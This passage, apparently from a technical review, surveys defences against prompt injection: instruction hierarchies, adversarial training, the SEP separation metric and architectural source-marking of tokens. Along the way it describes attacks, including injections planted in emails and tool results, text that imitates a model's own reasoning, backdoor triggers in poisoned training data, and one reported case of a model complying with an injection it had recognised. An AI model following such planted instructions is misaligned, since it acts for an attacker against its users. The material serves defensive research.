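The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injected instruction may not conflict with any other. For example, a user may ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward it to a stranger. The assistant can do both, and a literal reading of the rule would allow the forwarding unless a higher-ranked source had forbidden it. The 2024 hierarchy avoided this gap by having the model ignore every instruction it found on a web page.

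The tasks in IH-Challenge are kept easy so that a failure suggests the model prioritised the wrong instruction rather than lacked skill. A short program checks each reply, which gives the model less chance to score well by persuading a judge. An attacking model without safety training writes the lower-ranked message and tests drafts on the current version of the model being trained. One group of tasks penalises needless refusal, and when the researchers left it out, the model's average score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

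After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Its robustness rose from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Paid human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 11.7 per cent of their tasks, down from 36.2 per cent. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71 per cent.

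Other researchers have refined the examples or the ranking. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds preference pairs from two competing text-processing instructions, running each instruction as a Python program to produce the two replies. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is.

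GPT-Red, the system that later produced the self-copying injections, has an attacker that learns from its successes, unlike the one in IH-Challenge. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains this attacker and several defenders against one another. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it gets a reward if the injection works. A defender gets a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it cannot get the reward by refusing everything. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow style of attack. Training it against many defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

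OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Since GPT-5.2, it has trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of the system, and it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. In scenarios from a public injection contest, less than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, the lowest rate among the models the researchers compared. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9 per cent of direct attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1.

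Less is public about other companies' methods. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning against hostile inputs. According to the Meta-SecAlign paper, Google, like OpenAI, has a defence that gives text from tools a low priority. Neither description explains how the companies build their training examples.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides an open recipe for training models on strong attacks. For each training example, an attacking model makes 240 attempts against the current version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the best attempt goes into the training set. The researchers then reused that set to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

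They also changed the loss. SecAlign measures progress from the frozen copy's behaviour on the attacked input, where the copy falls for the attack. SecPO uses the copy's behaviour on the clean input instead. In the omelette example, suppose the copy sees only the name of the dish and gives the recipe −30 and the yoga answer −200. The old loss was already low for a model that had reached −55 for the recipe and −75 for the yoga answer. With the new loss, the bracket for the same model is (−55 + 30) − (−75 + 200) = −150, and the loss is about 15. Training therefore keeps correcting the model at almost full strength until the gap between the two replies is about as wide as it would be if nobody had asked about yoga.

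In the main test, an attacker had 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases and could adjust the injection after every failure. The attacker succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases against SecPO, 78.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3 per cent against the undefended Qwen model. Average utility on six other benchmarks stayed at about 89 per cent. The researchers conclude that "a model alone can be very robust", but they do not regard prompt injection as solved and recommend further layers of defence.

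### Learning the attacks or learning the rule

Critics object that such training may teach a model to recognise the attacks it has seen without teaching it to rank text by source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI partly agree, warning in the GPT-Red paper that models quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited set of attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

*SecOPD* (2026), a related recipe, gives the model finer-grained feedback on its own replies. Its results show that how well a defence performs can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. PISmith, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 9.0 per cent of cases against SecOPD, compared with 94.0 per cent against Meta-SecAlign. But when Chen and colleagues tested the same recipe against an attack that evolves its wording through repeated trials, the attack succeeded in 86.7 per cent of cases.

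Commercial systems also behave unevenly. In the tests for Meta-SecAlign, GPT-5 let through 0.2 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, where an injection tries to trigger a malicious tool call, but followed the planted instruction in 52.6 per cent of cases on SEP's ordinary text tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's figures were 2.3 and 74.6 per cent. A model that ranked text purely by its source should do well on both, so a low attack rate on AgentDojo does not show that a model has learned to rank text this way. The companies may have chosen to train against harmful actions and tolerate harmless deviations, and their services may contain filters that outsiders cannot see.

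Supporters reply that broader and harder examples lead to broader learning. The SecPO team tested this by retraining with the SecOPD recipe and changing only the planted instructions in its training set. The evolving attack's success rate fell from 86.7 to 34.4 per cent. The team's own model was trained only on text tasks, yet it became more resistant as an agent with tools. Its training included no instructions written into images, but none of the attacks that used them succeeded within 1,600 attempts. Against Meta-SecAlign, between 77 and 100 per cent did. These results are hard to explain as memorisation of particular phrases.

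OpenAI excluded whole datasets, all agentic coding and the strongest half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks from GPT-5.6's training. When tested on what had been excluded, the model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks, depending on the test. It had clearly learned something general, but it still failed often on the hardest tests.

Another reply relies on models that reason in words before they act, since they could apply the ranking as an explicit rule. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2025 in *Reasoning up the Instruction Ladder*, which uses reinforcement learning on automatically checkable instructions to teach models which instructions take priority. Guo and colleagues consider its attacks too fixed and its models too prone to refuse.

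Transcripts in the GPT-Red paper show that reasoning helps only if the model draws the right conclusion. Given the same planted text in a tool result, GPT-5.6 noted that the text was untrusted and went on with the user's task. GPT-5.4 recognized the text as an injection but still complied, writing "Need heed harness injection in description". Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate. GPT-Red planted text that its target mistook for its own earlier thoughts.

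The attacks that still work against SecPO suggest that more examples may help least when an injection presents the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's task. For instance, a project's instruction file might list an extra program that the agent supposedly has to write before the tests will pass. The researchers examined 140 successful injections on DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks. Many took this form, and in 75 of the 140 the model also completed the user's task. To resist such injections, the model has to judge which steps the user's request covers, because ignoring text that sounds like an attack is not enough.

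### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt the priorities a model learns by tampering with its training data. Developers often take fine-tuning examples from public collections or hire people to write them, and an attacker can contribute to either. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small share of poisoned examples can teach a model to obey any instruction that comes with a secret trigger.

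Applying StruQ or SecAlign afterwards did not remove the habit. In a phishing test on three models, more than 96 per cent of attacks with the trigger succeeded against either defence, while ordinary injections almost never got past SecAlign. This attack is much harder than sending an email, because it requires access to the training data as well as to something the model will later read. But the habit shows only when the trigger is present, so a developer who tests only with ordinary injections could release the model without noticing it.

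## Marking each token with its source

Fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to injection, but the words of an email still get the same embeddings as they would in the user's own request. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokeniser. Even when reserved markers separate instructions from other text, the network has to infer which side of a marker each word is on.

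Some researchers therefore want to change the network so that it marks every token with its source. In the ASIDE paper, Zverev and colleagues hypothesise that a model can separate instructions from data only if it explicitly represents which tokens to treat as instructions, from the first layer onward. Testing this requires a way to measure how well a model separates the two.

### A score for separation

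Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed such a measure. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data, whose output is a probability distribution over replies. The definition works for any architecture. It takes a task s, a text d and an extra instruction x, called the probe, and compares the replies when the probe is in the data with the replies when it is among the instructions:

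$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

D measures how much two distributions differ, the plus sign joins two texts, and the average is over triples drawn from a distribution p. A model that joins its two inputs scores zero, because both arrangements produce the string s + x + d. This is the same ambiguity as in the two requests about the office email. A model that never treats data as instructions would reply differently to the two arrangements in nearly every case and get a high score.

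Nobody can compute this score directly because the distribution p is unknown, there are too many possible replies to compare, and many companies do not reveal their models' output probabilities. The researchers instead use a witness, a word that almost always appears in the reply if the model carries out the probe and almost never otherwise.

In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. The text describes a product launch that met with indifference, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", a word that doesn't belong in an analysis of the product launch.

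A single word can show that the two distributions are far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "murder" appears in 95 per cent of replies when the probe is among the instructions and in 1 per cent when it is in the data. Sorting replies by whether they contain the word can only lower the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard choice for D. The full divergence must therefore be at least

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.95}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.05}\approx 2.9$$

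however the replies differ otherwise. Identical distributions would give zero.

The computable version needs only the text of two replies per item. For item i, let y_i^I be the reply with the probe among the instructions, y_i^D the reply with the probe in the data, and w_i the witness. The separation and utility scores are

$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}(g)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{w_i\in y_i^I\ \text{and}\ w_i\notin y_i^D\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{w_i\in y_i^I\}},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{uti}}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{w_i\in y_i^I\}$$

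Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes when they are among the instructions, but only 600 of those 800 when they are in the data. Its utility is 80 per cent, and its separation is 25 per cent because it didn't answer 200 of the 800 in the data. When the crow question was in the data, GPT-4 gave the sentiment and then answered the question. GPT-3.5 replied only "neutral", which counts as a success whether or not that was the right sentiment.

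### The SEP dataset and its first results

The researchers built a dataset of 9,160 such items called SEP, short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?". They wrote 30 general tasks by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these into 300 subtasks with instructions and texts to work on. They wrote 100 probe-witness pairs by hand and varied how insistently the probes were phrased. They placed each probe randomly at the beginning or end of the instruction or data, so that a model's preference for one position does not distort the score.

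The tests covered nine models, with instructions in the system message and data in the user message. Newer models have long since replaced all nine, so the results below, which cover six of them, are mainly of historical interest. The tuned prompt specified which part of the input the model should carry out, using the wording that had worked best for that model on separate data.

| Model | Separation | Separation with tuned prompt | Separation after fine-tuning | Utility | Utility after fine-tuning |
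|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | not tested | 79.2% | not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |

More capable models were no better at separating instructions from data, and within a model family they were often worse. The researchers suggest that a stronger model can do both tasks in one reply, while a weaker one manages only the first. They also warn that GPT-4's result with a tuned prompt may be too favourable, since GPT-4 wrote much of the dataset.

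Fine-tuning raised average separation across the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but average utility fell from 67.8 to 50.0 per cent. Zverev and colleagues took this as a reason to look for an architectural solution. LTBD has since weakened that argument by stopping nearly all SEP attacks on Llama 3 8B without making the model's answers worse.

However, low separation persists in unprotected models newer than the first nine. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) reports 24.3 per cent separation for Qwen3.5-9B, which answered 71.7 per cent of the probes in its data.

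### What the score leaves out

SEP's probes are harmless questions, and nobody revises them after a failure. A high score therefore shows that a model usually doesn't follow stray instructions, but not that it would resist a deliberate attack. Each item is also a single exchange, whereas an agent receives tool results over many steps.

Developers train chat models to answer users, so a model that answers a question in the user message may be doing what its developer intended, even when the question was meant as data. This may explain some of the low scores in the first tests.

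The separation score is also a poor measure of the quality of the replies. A model that returned an empty reply whenever its data contained an instruction would get 100 per cent. The score counts only the items whose probe the model answered when it was placed among the instructions, so a damaged model can score well on the few items that remain. When Penman trained Qwen3.5-9B with SecAlign's objective, separation was 95.4 per cent but utility was only 14.7 per cent, so the separation score was based on about one item in seven.

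Finally, a witness can appear in a reply even when the model did not carry out the probe. *SecOPD* describes two such cases, in which the witness is part of a longer word or the model quotes the probe. Both make a model look more obedient to its data than it is. The error can be small, though. Correcting the published grader for witnesses inside longer words raised the measured separation of Penman's own defence from 97.2 to 98.8 per cent.

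### A learned vector for each source

The simplest way to mark a token is to add a vector to its embedding. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses four learned vectors, one each for the system message, the user's request, outside data and the model's own output. These vectors add very few parameters. BERT, an earlier language model, used similar vectors to tell two parts of its input apart.

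The added vector lets attention depend on source from the first layer. Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i and s_i the vector for its source. Leaving aside position and normalisation, the match between a query at position i and a key at position j becomes

$$\big(W_Q(e_i+s_i)\big)\cdot\big(W_K(e_j+s_j)\big)=W_Qe_i\cdot W_Ke_j+W_Qe_i\cdot W_Ks_j+W_Qs_i\cdot W_Ke_j+W_Qs_i\cdot W_Ks_j$$

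where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The first term is the ordinary match between two words. The second and fourth depend on the source of the word at position j, so training can make the model give a word less weight when it comes from an email than when it comes from the user. Nothing forces training to do this, however, and the four terms simply add up, so a strong match between words can outweigh the source.

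In their main test of indirect injection, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and tried four handwritten attacks designed to make it print a certain word. With ordinary training data and reserved delimiters, the model resisted 50.6 per cent of attacks on average. Adding the source vectors raised this to 66.4 per cent. The largest gain was against an attack that fakes a finished reply and then adds a new instruction, where resistance rose from 7.2 to 40.4 per cent.

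When the training data included attacks, delimiters alone stopped 99.2 per cent of injections, which left little to improve. But when the researchers placed the injection at both the beginning and the end of the data, the vectors raised resistance from 82.9 to 90.3 per cent.

However, a wider set of 17 attacks on models trained with ordinary data suggests that marking every token with a vector is not enough on its own. When plain text separated the parts of the prompt, the vectors barely changed resistance, which was 24.8 per cent without them and 24.5 per cent with them. When reserved delimiters separated the parts, the vectors raised resistance from 24.8 to 51.0 per cent.

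### A quarter turn for data

ASIDE, short for Architecturally Separated Instruction-Data Embeddings, changes the whole embedding of a data token. It leaves instruction tokens as they are and rotates data tokens by a quarter turn. The method splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and applies the same rule to each pair:

$$(x_1,\,x_2)\;\mapsto\;(-x_2,\,x_1)$$

If a word had an embedding of only two numbers, (3, 1), it would enter the network as (3, 1) in an instruction and as (−1, 3) in an email. Both vectors have length √10, and their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles. The same holds for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, because each of its 2,048 pairs contributes zero to the dot product.

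Applying the same rotation to two word embeddings leaves the angle between them unchanged, so words with similar embeddings remain similar within the data. The model can therefore reuse much of what it learned in pretraining about how words relate. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. When Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3 8B, a quarter turn gave the best separation.

The ASIDE paper tested the method on six models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had no instruction training before they were fine-tuned on 51,800 ordinary examples from a version of the Alpaca dataset. None of the examples contained an attack, so any gain in resistance had to come from the change in architecture. The paper compared ASIDE with ISE and with a standard network that used reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which part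 was data.

ASIDE increased separation over the standard network by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The table gives the SEP separation scores for four of the models.

| Model | Standard network | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

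Mistral's gain is the largest but also the least certain, because its SEP utility fell from 45.0 to 25.3 per cent. Its new separation score therefore covers only about a quarter of the items. The researchers attribute the drop to a brittle measure, because Mistral's answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, improved slightly. SEP utility also fell for Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.3 to 63.0 per cent, but rose for Qwen3 8B.

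The researchers then ran four tests of indirect injection. BIPIA hides instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. The StruQ tests use the same kind of fixed attacks that Wu and colleagues used. Average attack success across the six models fell in all four tests.

| Test | Standard network | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection at the end | 45.6% | 28.1% |
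| StruQ, injection at both ends | 45% | 36% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen3 and Mistral account for nearly all of the improvement in the last row, and attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded slightly more often there. Qwen3's results without ASIDE varied widely between the three training runs, so the size of its gain is uncertain. The improvement on BIPIA's text tasks is more convincing, because attack success fell for every model.

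The success rate of attacks typed directly by a user fell by about nine points on two of four tests but hardly changed on the other two. All these tests use single requests. ASIDE has since failed when models had to use tools, as a later section describes.

### Why the added vector faded

ISE changed average attack success by no more than about two points on any of the four indirect tests. To find out why, the ASIDE paper trained simple classifiers to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens using a network's internal activity. It replaced the data in half of the prompts with another instruction, so that the classifiers could learn little from the wording.

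In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers were perfectly accurate at the embedding level for both ASIDE and ISE. ISE's mark faded in later layers, where the classifiers' accuracy fell to about the same level as for the standard network. Their accuracy remained highest for ASIDE.

One likely cause is normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. Suppose an embedding has length 10 and the source vector, at right angles to it, has length 1. The source vector makes up about a tenth of the length of their sum. If fine-tuning doubles the embedding's length, that share falls to about a twentieth, so after normalisation the source vector is about half as long as before. *Origin Is All You Need* identifies this dilution and counters it with a learned number that can enlarge the source vector. (Its method also lets source alter attention directly, which the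 next section covers.) A rotation avoids the problem because it turns the whole embedding, whatever its length.

The rotation is also harder to remove by accident. Suppose a layer multiplies every token's vector by a matrix M. An added vector s disappears if Ms = 0, which can happen even if M removes only one direction among thousands. A rotation R disappears for all possible embeddings only if MR = M, or M(R − I) = 0, where I is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. For a quarter turn, R − I is invertible, so M would have to be zero, which would erase the words as well. But a real network has nonlinear steps too, so it can still undo part of the rotation.

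The ASIDE paper tests whether later layers undo the marking by comparing each modified network with the standard one, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors at the last token. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For ASIDE, the cosine started near 0, rose to 0.8 by the eighth layer and ended at about 0.7. For ISE, it exceeded 0.9 by the ninth layer, so the network was behaving almost as if ISE had added no vectors.

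In another experiment, the team gave the probe tokens in SEP's data the unrotated embeddings used for instructions and left everything else unchanged. The model then carried out almost twice as many probes, which shows that the rotation caused much of the resistance.

A lasting mark doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. The classifiers could read the source well in Llama 3.1 8B, but 41.3 per cent of the StruQ attacks that put the injection at the end of the data succeeded against the ASIDE version, compared with 43.3 per cent against the standard network. On BIPIA's text tasks, ASIDE reduced the same model's attack success rate from 13.6 to 4.1 per cent. The network represented the source in both tests, but ordinary training examples may not have taught it how to use that information when the injection imitated a finished task.

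### Repeating the signal at every layer

If a mark fades on its way through the network, another remedy is to keep supplying it. Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR), which Kariyappa and Suh proposed in 2025, gives each layer its own set of learned source vectors. If x_ij is the vector of token i as it enters layer j, and k_i is the token's level of privilege, the layer receives

$$x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+S_j[k_i]$$

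where S_j[k_i] is layer j's vector for that level. A further set of vectors follows the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, three levels require 33 × 3 × 4,096 numbers. That is about 400,000, or 0.005 per cent of the model. Kariyappa and Suh compare this to the way position information moved from the input into every layer.

They compared delimiters, ISE and AIR on three models. They first trained each model to follow instructions using the Alpaca data, then trained it on examples with planted instructions, using either supervised fine-tuning on good replies or preference training like SecAlign's. After this training, at most about 1 per cent of handwritten attacks succeeded against any of the methods, too few to distinguish between them.

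The researchers therefore used an attack with full access to the model's weights. It adjusts a 100-token prefix step by step to make the model more likely to follow the planted instruction. The table shows the attack's success rates.

| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
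| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR did best in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report that it beat the next best method by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2, although the factor in the last row is only about 1.4. On SEP, AIR with preference training also best combined separation and utility. Supervised training sometimes made AIR less useful, for example by 4.2 per cent on AlpacaFarm for Llama 3.1 8B.

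ISE did better in these results than in the ASIDE comparison, clearly beating delimiters on the two larger models. Training on attacks may have taught the network to use the added vector. The vector's size also matters. Qwen's internal vectors are so large that Kariyappa and Suh had to make the initial source vectors five times larger before their defence worked well on it, and they made the same change for ISE. ISE may therefore have done poorly against ASIDE partly because of how it was tuned.

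More recent work suggests the mark may not have to be there from the first layer. Penman left Qwen3.5-9B's weights unchanged and trained small additional networks that alter the vectors of marked tokens at the input of every layer except the first. Marking the data raised SEP separation from 24.3 to 98.8 per cent, with no loss of utility. Adding a fixed vector per layer instead, much as AIR does, raised it to 98.4 per cent. When Penman also altered the first layer, the model became worse at quoting the marked text.

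Penman's training data resembled SEP, which makes these figures more favourable. But fine-tuning the model's weights on the same data with reserved markers achieved similar separation and cut SEP utility to 68.4 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for the per-layer vectors. This supports marking every token and suggests that the mark can be added after the first layer. An attacker with access to the weights still succeeded against the per-layer vectors on 72 per cent of 50 test items. Further training against such attacks reduced this to 14 per cent.

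Ye and colleagues see ISE, ASIDE and AIR as attempts to make roles more distinct in a model's representations. They argue that features an attacker can control still influence which role the model assigns to text. A later section examines this claim.

### Who assigns the labels

All these methods assume that the application knows where each token came from and labels it correctly before the network runs. The sender of an email cannot change the email's label through what they write, because the label is not part of the text. *Origin Is All You Need* points out that the application only has to identify which source a passage came through, not judge what it says.

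Labeling text with the wrong source weakens the protection. When Wu and colleagues gave outside data the vector meant for the user's text, their models' resistance to the simplest attack fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Web text that a user pastes into a request would get the same wrong label.

Some text, such as an attached manual whose steps the user wants the assistant to follow, has no obvious label. ASIDE has only two categories and is meant for applications whose designers can decide in advance which text belongs in each. Zverev and colleagues exclude general chat assistants from its scope because these would have to determine the role of each passage as they go.

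The model's own words are another difficult case, since an assistant may copy a sentence from a hostile email into its draft. *Origin Is All You Need* ranks text written by the model above the user's, so the copied sentence would gain authority. Kariyappa and Suh rank the model's replies lowest, below outside data, so the same sentence would lose authority.

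## Limiting attention by source

A strong match between two tokens can still outweigh a source mark on their embeddings. A stronger proposal changes the attention calculation so that a token's source limits how much other positions can attend to it.

The change is a number added to each score before the softmax. Let s_ij be the ordinary score between positions i and j, let r_i and r_j be the sources of the tokens there, and let b(r_i, r_j) be the number for that pair of sources. Since exp(s + b) equals e^b times exp(s), the attention weight becomes

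$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,b(r_i,r_j)}\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{\,b(r_i,r_l)}\exp(s_{il})}$$

If b is 0 for every pair, nothing changes. A b of −2.3 cuts a token's attention weight to about a tenth before normalisation, and a b of minus infinity removes the token, which is how transformers already hide later tokens. Multiplying attention weights and adding to the scores are therefore the same operation, as Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*.

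### Four rings

*Origin Is All You Need* applies this idea in a design called Provenance-Aware Transformers. The application gives every token a ring number. Ring 0 is the operator's system prompt, ring 1 is the model's own earlier output, ring 2 is the user's request and other text that the application permits, and ring 3 is untrusted external text.

The ring number enters the network in two places. At the input, the network adds a learned vector for the token's ring to its embedding, as ISE does, but first multiplies that vector by a learned scale α:

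$$x_i=E_{\mathrm{tok}}[t_i]+\alpha\,E_{\mathrm{org}}[r_i]$$

The scale, which counters the dilution caused by normalisation, starts at 0.1 and can grow during training. The second place is attention, where each layer runs several calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. All heads in all layers share one table of numbers to add to the attention scores. The table below shows the starting values of this shared table, where δ is a large positive number.

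| Token that draws | From ring 0 | From ring 1 | From ring 2 | From ring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring 0, operator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring 1, model's output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −δ |
| Ring 2, user | 0 | 0 | 0 | −δ |
| Ring 3, outside text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty in the model's row limits how much a reply takes directly from an email. The penalty in the user's row limits an indirect route, in which a user message that comes after the email picks up some of its content and passes it to the reply. The operator's row needs no penalty because the system prompt comes first, so the ordinary causal mask already prevents it from attending to the email. Outside text can attend to anything, since this does no harm unless a later token attends to the outside text.

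An email can still affect a reply indirectly. The model can attend to its own earlier words without a penalty, so any influence the email has on the first words of the reply can pass to the rest at full strength.

The paper does not give a value for δ, and training can change the whole table. If δ were 5, the starting penalty would cut a token's share of attention to about 0.7 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, the table, the four source vectors and the scale add only 16,401 numbers, but fine-tuning also adjusts the model's existing weights.

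### Two stages of training

The first stage teaches the model to work with the new parts before it meets any attack. It uses 105,000 ordinary examples with ring numbers. About three quarters are conversations, and the rest are exam questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two extra losses shape the source vectors e_0 for the operator and e_2 for the user:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}}=\left(\frac{e_0\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_0\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}\right)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{auth}}=\max\big(0,\ \lVert e_2\rVert-\lVert e_0\rVert+m\big)$$

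The first loss is smallest when the two vectors are at right angles. The second falls to zero once the operator's vector is longer than the user's by at least the margin m.

The second stage teaches the model to ignore ring 3. Its 60,200 examples build on tasks from the SEP dataset. Anthropic's model Claude wrote new texts for these tasks and a one-sentence correct answer to each. In 24,079 examples, the researchers inserted a probe at a random point in the text, using nine attack patterns. The target answer stayed the same, so the model had to respond as if the probe were absent. Most of the other examples are the same texts without a probe.

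The labels in this stage make the task easier than in a real application. Only the planted probe gets ring 3, while the text around it gets ring 2. A mail program can detect that an email came from a stranger, but not which sentence is the attack, so it would have to put the whole email in ring 3, including the parts the user wants to know about.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers also fine-tuned each model without rings to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data. The table gives attack success rates for two of their four models. The SEP test contains held-out examples like those in training. The other three datasets use tasks and attacks that were not in the training data. The model has to classify texts in PI-Attack and DataSentinel, and solve problems in Math-Tutor.

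| Test | Llama 3 8B, undefended | Trained without rings | Trained with rings | Mistral 7B, undefended | Trained without rings | Trained with rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 43.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% | 51.7% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 35.9% | 1.5% | 0% |

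The rings made no useful difference on familiar attacks, because training alone had already brought the attack success rate below 1 per cent. They helped with unfamiliar attacks, most clearly on PI-Attack, which has 8,256 examples. The DataSentinel figures are less certain because that dataset has only 178 examples, and the percentages are consistent with a set of 58 attacks, in which case 8.6 per cent would be five successes.

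The researchers then attacked Llama 3 8B with full access to its weights. One method, GCG, searches for a string of tokens to append to the injection. Its success rate was 50.7 per cent against the undefended model, 3.2 per cent after training without rings and 1.4 per cent with them. The rings mattered more against NeuExe, which searches for a trigger that gets the model to carry out the accompanying instruction. It succeeded in 48.4 per cent of cases against the undefended model, 19.7 per cent without rings and 1.6 per cent with them. (Elsewhere the paper gives the last figure as 0.87 per cent.)

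*Origin Is All You Need* attributes this resistance to the labels, which the attacker cannot change by editing the text. The attacker can still look for text that matches the model's queries more strongly, and raising the attention score by δ cancels the penalty. Each search ran for 2,000 steps and had to find one string that worked across many prompts, so a longer search aimed at a single prompt might do better.

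When the researchers set the attention table to zero in the finished Llama model but left the source vectors in place, attack success rose to 72.0 per cent on SEP and 89.7 per cent on DataSentinel, far above the rates for the undefended model. They conclude that suppression needs an explicit gate in attention. But the result shows only that a model trained with such a gate comes to depend on it, since the version without rings had learned to resist most of the same attacks through its ordinary weights.

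Removing the first training stage hardly changed attack success but made the model less useful. With both stages, a judge model preferred the defended Llama's answers to the original's in 48.8 per cent of comparisons, close to parity. Without the first stage, the figure fell to 28.7 per cent. With both stages, Mistral did worse than Llama, at 42.7 per cent.

These comparisons used 805 general requests of the kind a user types, so they don't show whether the model can still use a document in ring 3. The paper concedes that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 text as strongly as an injection. When the researchers put jailbreak prompts in ring 3, none succeeded on any of three models, although the training had included no jailbreaks. This result is consistent with that suppression, since a model that disregards everything in ring 3 would also resist the jailbreaks.

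### Why some influence has to remain

Suppose an application replaced −δ with minus infinity and closed every detour as well. The reply y could then depend on the user's instruction I but not on the email D:

$$p(y\mid I,D)=p(y\mid I)\quad\text{for every }D$$

No injection in the email could succeed, but the model would produce the same summary whatever the email contained, and it couldn't warn the user about a suspicious sentence.

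Hard masks of this kind do work between texts that don't need to affect each other. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) applies one to systems that retrieve several documents to answer a question. Tokens in one document cannot attend to tokens in another, though they can still attend to the task instruction. This keeps a planted document from altering how the model represents the other documents. But the model has to draw on the documents to answer, so the mask alone doesn't stop it from following an instruction in one of them.

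*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme that ranks all sources by trust, and offers a proof that lower-ranked text cannot influence anything ranked above it. But the masking rule printed in the paper is the reverse of what the proof requires. It stops low-ranked positions from attending to high-ranked text, but lets high-ranked positions attend to low-ranked text such as a hostile web page. Even if the rule were corrected, a reply that summarised the page would need the page's rank or a lower one, because no higher-ranked position could attend to the page.

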